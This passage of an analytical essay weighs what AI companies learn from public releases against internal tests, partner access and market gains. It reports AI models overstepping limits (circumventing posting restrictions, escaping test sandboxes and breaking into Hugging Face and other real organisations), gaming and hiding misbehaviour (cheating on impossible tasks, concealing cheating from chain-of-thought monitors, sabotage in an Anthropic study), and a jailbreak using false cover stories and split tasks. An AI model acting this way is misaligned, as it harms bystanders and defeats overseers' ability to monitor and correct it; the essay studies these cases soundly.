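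None of these developments settles whether ChatGPT caused a death. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Spies and malware writers

Companies have a stronger case when it comes to deliberate misuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish threat reports about what they find.

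In November 2025, Anthropic reported that two months earlier it had detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The attackers got into a small number of their targets.

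Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and the authorities, and built better classifiers to detect similar attacks. The company can apply what it learned about the attack pattern to later models, which makes the response more useful than a patch for one jailbreak.

Anthropic could have learned some of this without real spies. People had been using false stories to get around refusals since the first weeks of ChatGPT, and splitting up a forbidden task was a familiar trick too. Testers can also measure whether a model can break into a practice network. But they couldn't have known that a capable group was ready to hand most of a real operation to an AI agent, or what that would look like in the logs. Releasing the model only to vetted customers would probably have kept this group out and prevented the harm, but Anthropic wouldn't have learned from the attack.

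Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secrets it had found, so the attackers had to check its work. This fits the companies' argument for learning from AI systems while they are still weak. But Anthropic published few technical details, and security researchers complained that they could not verify how much Claude had done.

OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a smaller case, which the company named ScopeCreep. A Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware and hid it in a fake version of a tool for video game players. The developer used a series of accounts with temporary email addresses, abandoning each one after asking for a single small improvement. OpenAI banned the accounts and saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

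ScopeCreep taught more about monitoring than about models. Criminals were already known to be interested in using chatbots to write malware, and a single request to fix some code gives a tester no reason to object. The evidence was the connection between accounts, which exists only when a real person is trying to hide. OpenAI could use that to look for the same habits elsewhere, but the main change it reported in this case was that one developer lost some accounts that were easy to replace.

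Both cases are better evidence for keeping a product open to the public than for rushing out the next one, since a company that delays the next release and spends the extra months on detection may catch attackers earlier. We also can't tell from threat reports how much misuse the companies missed.

### Google's image generator and search answers

Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had asked for historical scenes and got, among other things, Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The system had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

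Ordinary testing would have caught this. Google had deliberately changed how the system depicted people, so an obvious check was to request images of groups whose appearance is historically documented. A tester would have needed a few dozen requests at most. Google took about six months to bring the feature back, with a new model, and little of what it learned in that time depended on the size of the launch.

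Google had a better excuse for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it put at the top of search results for everyone in the United States in May 2024. One summary repeated an old Reddit joke about putting glue in pizza sauce, and another took advice to eat a small rock every day from a satirical article. Google pointed out that hardly anybody had asked how many rocks to eat before, and that nothing compares with millions of people trying new searches. It also said the summaries broke its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million distinct searches. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 21 million searches to have a good chance of seeing such a violation.

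But that figure covers only breaches of Google's policies, a narrower category than foolish advice. Testers who knew that the system summarised web pages could also have looked up a few satirical articles and asked the questions those articles pretended to answer, rather than searching at random. Google had already been running an opt-in version for about a year, so either that trial had not revealed the weakness or Google had not acted on it.

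Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forum users. The rock and glue answers stopped, but the wider problem returned with more serious errors. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading medical information, such as telling people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food, which specialists said was the opposite of what patients need. Google then removed some summaries about liver tests. It had learned from the first episode to limit joke content, which is easier than detecting medical errors in a summary.

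### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posts publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to review changes more strictly, publish the instructions and monitor Grok around the clock. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed another change, which was live for 16 hours and included instructions that encouraged Grok to be blunt and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering.

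Each time, a small change to a live product had large effects. xAI could have had the altered chatbot answer a few thousand recent posts before letting it publish any, which is the simplest form of deployment simulation. Extremist posts were not rare on X, so the test would probably have included some. The July failure damages xAI's record more than the earlier one because it came two months after the company promised to review such changes properly.

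The third failure did the most harm. Around the end of 2025, people on X discovered that Grok would, on request, edit photographs of real women to show them in a bikini or less and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked such edits of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

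It is hard to find any safety lesson here that required a launch. Websites that undress people in photographs had been harming people for years, so asking Grok to do the same was among the first things a competent tester would have tried. xAI also had a warning from its own product in August 2025, when a journalist at the Verge found that Grok's video tool would show Taylor Swift topless without being asked for nudity. Google could at least plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen some of its users' searches, and its worst answers of 2024 were easy to laugh at.

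### Who paid

The April update embarrassed OpenAI for a week and led to some engineering work and a public apology of sorts. Users got bad advice, and a few may have suffered much more serious harm, although nobody has separated the effects of those few days from those of the versions before and after. The company kept growing and was worth $500 billion by November 2025.

Some of the people allegedly harmed never chose to use the product. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over the two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing over a school shooting in February 2026. They claim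 that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). If that is true, the company's monitoring worked, and the failure was in how people responded to the flag.

The women in Grok's images and the organisations attacked with Claude's help were bystanders too. They hadn't accepted any terms of service, couldn't protect themselves by quitting the product and got none of its benefits. A company that judges a launch by how its users respond will tend to overlook such people, since they don't appear in its A/B tests.

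The improvements also upset some users, who had grown attached to GPT-4o, found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let adults choose a friendlier personality, at a time of strong competitive pressure. Chatbots may also have helped many people in moments of distress. No public estimate compares that benefit with the harm, so nobody can yet say whether the lessons about distress were worth it.

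The lawsuits could make OpenAI pay for more of the harm to users. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design. A federal court in Florida has already treated a chatbot made by another company, Character.AI, as a product for such claims, according to the National Law Review. If the California court does the same and the families prove their case, OpenAI could owe damages for a defective design even if it had taken reasonable care, and it would have to budget for such damages before a launch.

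## What have companies learned without a public release?

In 2026 AI companies published detailed accounts of serious failures in models that the public couldn't use. They found these failures during training, in tests, in work by their own staff and through chosen partners. Some of the failures harmed outsiders, so a model can do damage without a public release.

### A model for long tasks

OpenAI built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI described the model's failures in July 2026, it said that the model often kept looking for a way around technical restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually stopped when they met one.

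In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. But the task came from a public contest, whose rules were to post results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the contest's rules and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions meant to stop it. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't take back what the model had published.

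In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to something no overseer would have approved. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, so they could easily miss this.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient in one case, where the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, although the command timed out before it ran.

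OpenAI cites all this as support for iterative deployment. The evidence supports learning from use, but not the need for a public release, because a limited group of employees was enough and OpenAI could cut off their access as soon as something went wrong. The model made the GitHub post during an internal test rather than in an employee's daily work.

Companies can also learn more from a small group of users when the product does long tasks. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 actions. If each chatbot conversation counts as one action, then by the 3/p rule it takes about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. An agent that takes 2,000 actions in a session reaches that number in 15 sessions. Real failures aren't spread so evenly, and 15 sessions of programming won't show what the agent does with a customer's bank account. Still, a few dozen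 employees can find an agent's common failures much sooner than they could find a chatbot's.

### What training and testing revealed

Some lessons are about what training does to a model, and users can't learn these. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described an accident at Google. The company meant to penalise a model for cheating on its training tasks, but the penalty also fell on the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning that it was cheating.

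The run was small and was not part of any production model, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to cheating appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating appeared 26% more often in its solutions. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, so the reasoning-based penalty probably caused the change.

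A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the number of cheats actually rose by 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. No user could have worked this out, because it required comparing two training runs and seeing the reasoning in both.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in models that it did release. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's disclosure that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the scoring system. By the 3/p rule, inspecting about 40 random episodes would have given a 95% chance of finding an affected one. Redwood guesses that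 noticing the problem should have taken one person a few hours. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Customers were using those two earlier models, but their use didn't reveal the error in time to keep it out of Mythos's training.

To study the effects of cheating, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) taught a model some ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to pretend that it shared its trainers' aims, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code. Standard safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that released such a model as a chatbot might have received good reports from users and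 learned nothing about the danger.

Companies also measure cheating by giving a model tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so that any apparent success must be a cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, gives the results for impossible programming problems and for impossible tasks on a computer's graphical interface:

| Model and task | Cheating, no special instruction | Cheating, when told not to |
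|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Mythos Preview, graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |

In the third row, the instruction not to cheat was associated with more cheating. This is useful for a company to know before it relies on such an instruction in a product, and Anthropic could learn it without involving any customers.

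Tests have also changed the terms of a release. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and after pre-release tests it put Opus 4, the stronger model, under stricter safeguards. Outside testers can also find failures if a company gives them access. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute caught agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions in its tests. One agent had tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

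### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. Companies run such tests with fewer safeguards than their products have, to measure what the underlying model can do. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had never intended to release did most of this.

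The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they left one another messages, shared what they had found and divided up the work. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The test was therefore partly the cause, because it gave very persistent agents impossible problems and no good way to give up. Many agents already had the answer the test required but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grading also checked how they had got it.

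In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how much this mattered, and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face began within a week, but OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until 19 July. Microsoft had similarly failed to act on user complaints about Sydney, so companies can overlook warnings from their own staff as well as from users.

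OpenAI published its account of the long-task model on 20 July, the day its investigators connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards since it restored access. That may have been true of the long-task model, but the break-in was much worse, and OpenAI's agents had just carried it out during separate tests with reduced safeguards.

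Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude had been playing capture the flag, a standard security exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

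Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four it recognised that the target was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that was available to anyone for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this might be the real internet but had talked itself out of the idea.
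- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people want). That is reasonable for the third model, which stopped, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop and didn't. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in the newest model's behaviour but cautions that three incidents aren't an experiment.

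Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Once Anthropic searched all the transcripts, it found the first suspicious runs the same day and identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, so the company could have known months sooner. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

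OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their test environments and monitoring, and OpenAI delayed some of its training. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also temporarily halted training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that European officials were moving towards formal investigations of both companies by December.

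These incidents complicate the comparison between testing and early release. In the worked example based on Gans's model, a test without users was the best choice because it exposed nobody to harm. The tests of 2026 exposed people who hadn't agreed to take part. The versions tested were also more dangerous than the ones Anthropic sells, since it says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. But releasing a model sooner wouldn't remove the need for these tests, because a company has to know what a model can do before it can choose safeguards. The companies need to run safer tests, which they can do without changing a launch date.

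Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called instead for open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," he said in a statement reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Events partly support his view. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had published an account of what went wrong in its tests. But Anthropic needed only the account, which OpenAI could publish without releasing the model.

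### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had held back a model in 2022, but it chose a restricted release for Claude Mythos. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). More than 40 other organisations also took part, according to the unofficial guide mythos.one. Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in credits for using the model. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the project a departure from how companies had released their leading models.

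Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited the release because Mythos might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences. There was concrete evidence for this safety case for delay. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including at least one in every major operating system and web browser.

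Before the project began, Anthropic had already learned from its own work that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, so it didn't need dozens of partners to discover that. The partners could check and repair their own products before attackers had a similar model. That reduces harm, but most of the knowledge gained is about faults in other people's software, and only a little is about how Claude fails.

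Critics raised several objections to the restriction. By 22 April somebody claimed to have gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's marketing had in effect challenged people to try. He added that defenders outside the programme could only wait for its findings, and that even the possibility of a leak made them more anxious. A restricted release protects the public only while it keeps unauthorised users out, and it helps the defenders the company chooses. A small hospital has as much reason to fear a cyberattack as a large bank, but it is far less likely to be chosen.

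Choosing who gets access also limits what a company can learn. Glasswing's partners wanted to protect their software, so they had no reason to use Mythos as a criminal would. They could report that the model missed a flaw or invented one, but they couldn't show how criminals would try to get around its safeguards. OpenAI learned about spam from the GPT-3 beta because it let in strangers, some of whom were spammers.

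Anthropic has since made restricted access a regular part of its releases. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Anthropic described the 5.1 versions, which followed in September, as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a different Claude model, while Mythos answers more of them for approved organisations. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply to join. Google took a similar approach that month, offering Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of cyber defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

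A company can release most of a model's abilities, withhold the most dangerous ones from the general public, and still learn from millions of ordinary conversations. The choice between releasing a model and withholding it is therefore less stark than people debating early release usually assume.

### The case against holding back

Some people who are very worried about AI think that restrictions like these may do more harm than good. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the blog AI Futures Notes, makes the fullest argument. A company can use a new model for its own research long before the public gets it. If that model has harmful goals or serves only a few people, the essay argues, it could pass those goals on to the stronger models it helps to build. A check just before one of those successors is released may then come too late, because the successor may be able to hide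 its aims and pass the safety tests, or to influence the people who decide.

Delay also has drawbacks. The essay argues that a wide gap between private and public models leaves society less able to understand AI and respond to it, and concentrates the most powerful systems in a few hands. The gap also keeps useful tools from people outside the companies, including safety researchers who would study the models or use them in their work. On this view, giving access to selected partners does little to fix this, because it misses most of the benefits of a full release, such as broad public awareness of what AI can do.

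If a company always releases each model four months after finishing it, the public sees the same steps as it would without the delay, only four months later. A sudden, larger jump comes when the company skips a model or ends a long delay all at once. But even a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. If some measure of a model's ability doubles every four months, a four-month delay leaves the public with a model half as capable as the company's own. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves the public with a model one-sixteenth as capable, and outsiders would be debating technology far less advanced than what insiders had.

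The essay applies this to Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026. It judges that the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. That standard leaves out harms well short of a global catastrophe, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks, and Mythos had found thousands of flaws that attackers could try to exploit. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but it calls the medium-term effect unclear and expects the long-term effect to be bad because society would be less prepared.

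Another drawback of release is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers, which would accelerate the whole race. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside, though it guesses that the benefits outweigh it. It also says that delaying public release might be worthwhile as a first step towards delaying internal use.

The events of July 2026 support the essay's premise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and no rule about public launches would have stopped them. The events support the essay's conclusion less, because it is hard to see how a public release would have warned Hugging Face or Anthropic's victims. Outside scrutiny followed without a release, as METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, and Anthropic began arranging for METR to review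 its transcripts. Such groups can study a private model in more depth than a member of the public could, but there are few of them and they need the company's permission.

This argument gives only limited support to a company that wants to justify an early launch. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use, so a company that slowed all three would satisfy it. For models that can automate most AI research, the essay even recommends public release before companies use them for that research. OpenAI tried its long-task model on its own staff first. The two approaches are partly compatible, since staff could begin with work where mistakes do little harm, and the essay itself prefers lower-stakes settings to AI research for a model's first use. Most of the essay's case concerns who holds power and whether society has time to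 adapt, rather than what the developer learns, and those reasons would hold even if users never found a fault.

### Who could have taught each lesson

The table compares the main kinds of lesson, including some from earlier launches, by the smallest group known to have been enough.

| Kind of lesson | Who was enough | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How training can hide or spread misbehaviour | Researchers, with no users | Google's misapplied penalty |
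| What help a model could give an attacker | The company's testers | The flaws that Mythos found |
| How an agent behaves over hours of work | Staff | OpenAI's long-task model |
| Whether software makers can use a dangerous ability for defence | Chosen partners | Project Glasswing |
| Which kinds of misuse are common | Developers in a restricted beta, and their users | Spam written with GPT-3 |
| How many people in crisis turn to a chatbot | The public | OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT |
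| How spies organise a real attack with an agent | The public | The 2025 attacks with Claude Code |

The last two lessons are about people more than models, and staff and partners are poor substitutes for the public. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, three or four people in a company of 5,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That calculation assumes employees resemble the public, but they are all adults with jobs who know how chatbots work, and few would confide in one while their employer was reading the transcripts.

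## What does early release earn in the market?

People who try a chatbot early may keep using it, and a large audience attracts investors, staff and business customers. ChatGPT brought OpenAI all of these. Anthropic and Google also had chatbots in 2022 but didn't release them to the public until 2023, so what happened to them later is the nearest thing to an experiment on how much a company loses by waiting.

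### How being first can pay

Someone who has learned to use one chatbot has little reason to try another that is about as good, especially if the first one remembers their past conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time. Habit could explain this, but ChatGPT also became far more capable over the same years, so people may have been responding to a better product.

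A large audience then brings other advantages. Investors will pay more for a company with many users, and it can spend their money on chips and training. Engineers like to work for a company that is winning, and they notice when it stops winning. In 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer wrote to colleagues partly to reassure those demoralised by Anthropic's growth, according to a Reuters report in Inside Retail. Employers may buy the chatbot that their staff already use at home. People who rate a chatbot's answers give the company free data for improving it.

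### The same logs serve safety and sales

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a view close to Altman's about what companies can learn from users. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". He said that each new model has good uses Anthropic hadn't expected and that he expects bad ones too, so the company monitors how people use its models.

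Through this kind of monitoring, a company can find customers as well as dangers. Suppose ten thousand people ask a chatbot to check their rental contracts. The safety team can look for bad legal advice, the product team can see that people might pay for a legal assistant, and an advertising team can see who is about to move house. All three teams need the same conversations, so collecting them doesn't show which purpose matters most to the company. Its choices when those purposes conflict reveal more. They conflicted over the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which users liked but OpenAI's testers had doubts about.

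Advertising raises the commercial value of what a company learns about its users. By February 2026, OpenAI planned to sell ads on ChatGPT. Amodei said that month, in a transcript from The Singju Post (2026), that Anthropic dislikes ads because the detailed information a model has about its user could be exploited or sold. A company can also profit from observing its customers without selling ads.

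### How far ahead is ChatGPT?

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days (Willison, 2025). OpenAI later counted 100 million weekly users within a year, a billion in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Darth Sahara's (2026) *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had planned to reach a billion about seven months sooner. In December 2026, more than 100 million ChatGPT users, or about one in twelve, were paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

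Investors followed the users. In January 2023, less than two months after the launch, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI that newspapers put at $10 billion. The launch doesn't explain all of that investment, because the two companies had reportedly been discussing further investment since the autumn. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The company was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public that June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

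The companies' own user counts are hard to compare. OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google reports monthly users of its Gemini app, which includes people who use it less often. Two market-research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, make independent estimates.

| Who counted, and when | What the number covers | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies, September–October 2026 | Weekly users of ChatGPT, monthly users of Gemini | 1.2 billion | Over 1 billion | Not published |
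| Sensor Tower, May 2026 | Monthly users, by one method for every app | 1.1 billion | 662 million | 245 million |
| Similarweb, August 2026 | Monthly users of Claude's mobile app only | – | – | 157 million |

Sensor Tower's figures allow the fairest comparison. It estimates that ChatGPT had about 55% of the three apps' combined users. That isn't quite a market share, because many people use more than one chatbot and the total leaves out other chatbots, such as Meta AI. Google reported 900 million Gemini users that month, more than a third above Sensor Tower's estimate. By either count, ChatGPT was still well ahead three and a half years after its launch.

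Spending is a better measure than user counts of which company leads among business customers. ChatGPT had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, as DoNews also notes, but an employee with a cheap subscription and an engineer whose agents run all night each count as one user.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic has given slightly different reasons for holding back its first Claude. In 2023 the company said it had put safety research first. In early 2025 Amodei said it had been unsure of the model's safety and hadn't wanted to start a race, and he put the delay at roughly six months. A year later he mentioned only the race, and said waiting had probably gained the world a few months. These reasons are compatible, and Amodei has consistently said that the decision hurt Anthropic commercially. He called it "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably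 lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022 and opened its consumer app on 11 July 2023. The delay was more than a year counted from training, or about seven months counted from the release of ChatGPT. Restraint can't account for all of that time, since Anthropic also had to build the product and find enough computing power to run it.

Claude did end up far behind ChatGPT with consumers. Sensor Tower estimated that it had less than a quarter as many monthly users in May 2026. But Anthropic made other choices that kept its audience small. It concentrated on selling to businesses, it doesn't make models that generate images or videos, and it turned down ads that could have paid for more free use. Meta AI came out two months after Claude's app and, by Meta's count, reached a billion monthly users within 20 months because Meta had put it into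 WhatsApp and Instagram. An earlier release might have made Claude a household name, but it wouldn't have given Anthropic an app as widely used as WhatsApp to put Claude into.

Anthropic caught up in sales to businesses. The table shows its revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year. Most of the figures come from the investment firm InterCapital, and the July 2025 figure is from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

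| Date | Anthropic's revenue, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| July 2025 | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's amended securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026 (a rate of $68 billion a year), up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing.

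About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in June, and more than 1,000 customers were each paying over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026). InterCapital puts the business share at about 85%. Neither percentage measures Anthropic's market share, which depends on how much businesses spend on all AI suppliers.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude, including the share it passes to Amazon or Google for selling the service, while OpenAI counts only what is left after it pays Microsoft. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud partner got $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80. OpenAI has told investors and staff that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars, while Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice. Even after a large correction,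 Anthropic's growth would still be very fast. Investors seem to agree, since they valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, above OpenAI for the first time. In December 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, Amodei thought it would probably pass OpenAI in revenue within a year, according to Fortune (2026).

Reuters estimates that Anthropic spent about three years catching up and says this changed in late 2025, when the company released a powerful update to Claude Code. Claude Code had begun as an internal tool, and Amodei said that Anthropic understood how to use AI for programming because so many of its staff write code. So Anthropic got some of its most valuable commercial lessons from internal use. It also learned from its rival when Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around the end of 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

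Anthropic also held back a model when it had far more to lose. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, although it limited Claude Mythos to the organisations in Project Glasswing for much of that time. Customers could buy its other models, and publicity about Mythos may have helped to sell them, so the growth doesn't show that the restriction cost nothing. But the company could evidently grow without selling its strongest model to everyone at once.

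### Google's late start

Google demonstrated a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but mostly kept it inside the company in 2022. It released Bard, later renamed Gemini, in March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT. Hurrying to catch up also hurt the company. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

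Bard had a weak start, but Gemini now has the second-largest audience in Sensor Tower's comparison. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app gained 350 million monthly users in the year to October 2026. That is growth of about 54%, while ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about 50%, from 800 million to 1.2 billion. On these counts, Google has stopped falling behind but is barely closing the gap.

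ChatGPT hasn't ruined Google's main business either. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives search revenue of $63 billion for the third quarter, up 12% from a year earlier. Revenue from Google's cloud business, which sells computing and AI to other companies, rose 103%. In 2023, Microsoft launched a search chatbot, the new Bing, six weeks before Google launched its own, but that lead evidently did Google no lasting damage.

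Few companies could have recovered as Google did. It could use its search profits to fund the effort to catch up, and it could put Gemini on Android phones. It also makes money when Anthropic sells Claude through Google's cloud, so it could gain from the AI boom even where its own chatbot lost.

### Was Anthropic's delay a sign of restraint?

If waiting was expensive, it might show that Anthropic meant what it said about safety. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, made this argument in a paper for CSET. Their subject was costly signals, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something and are therefore more believable than talk. They distinguished four kinds:

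- public commitments that would be embarrassing to break ("tying hands")
- money spent at the outset ("sunk costs")
- costs that the sender will go on paying in the future ("installment costs")
- costs paid at the outset that the sender may later earn back ("reducible costs")

The 2023 paper "Decoding Intentions" classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because the company was giving up future revenue. The paper argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. It found the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 a less convincing signal.

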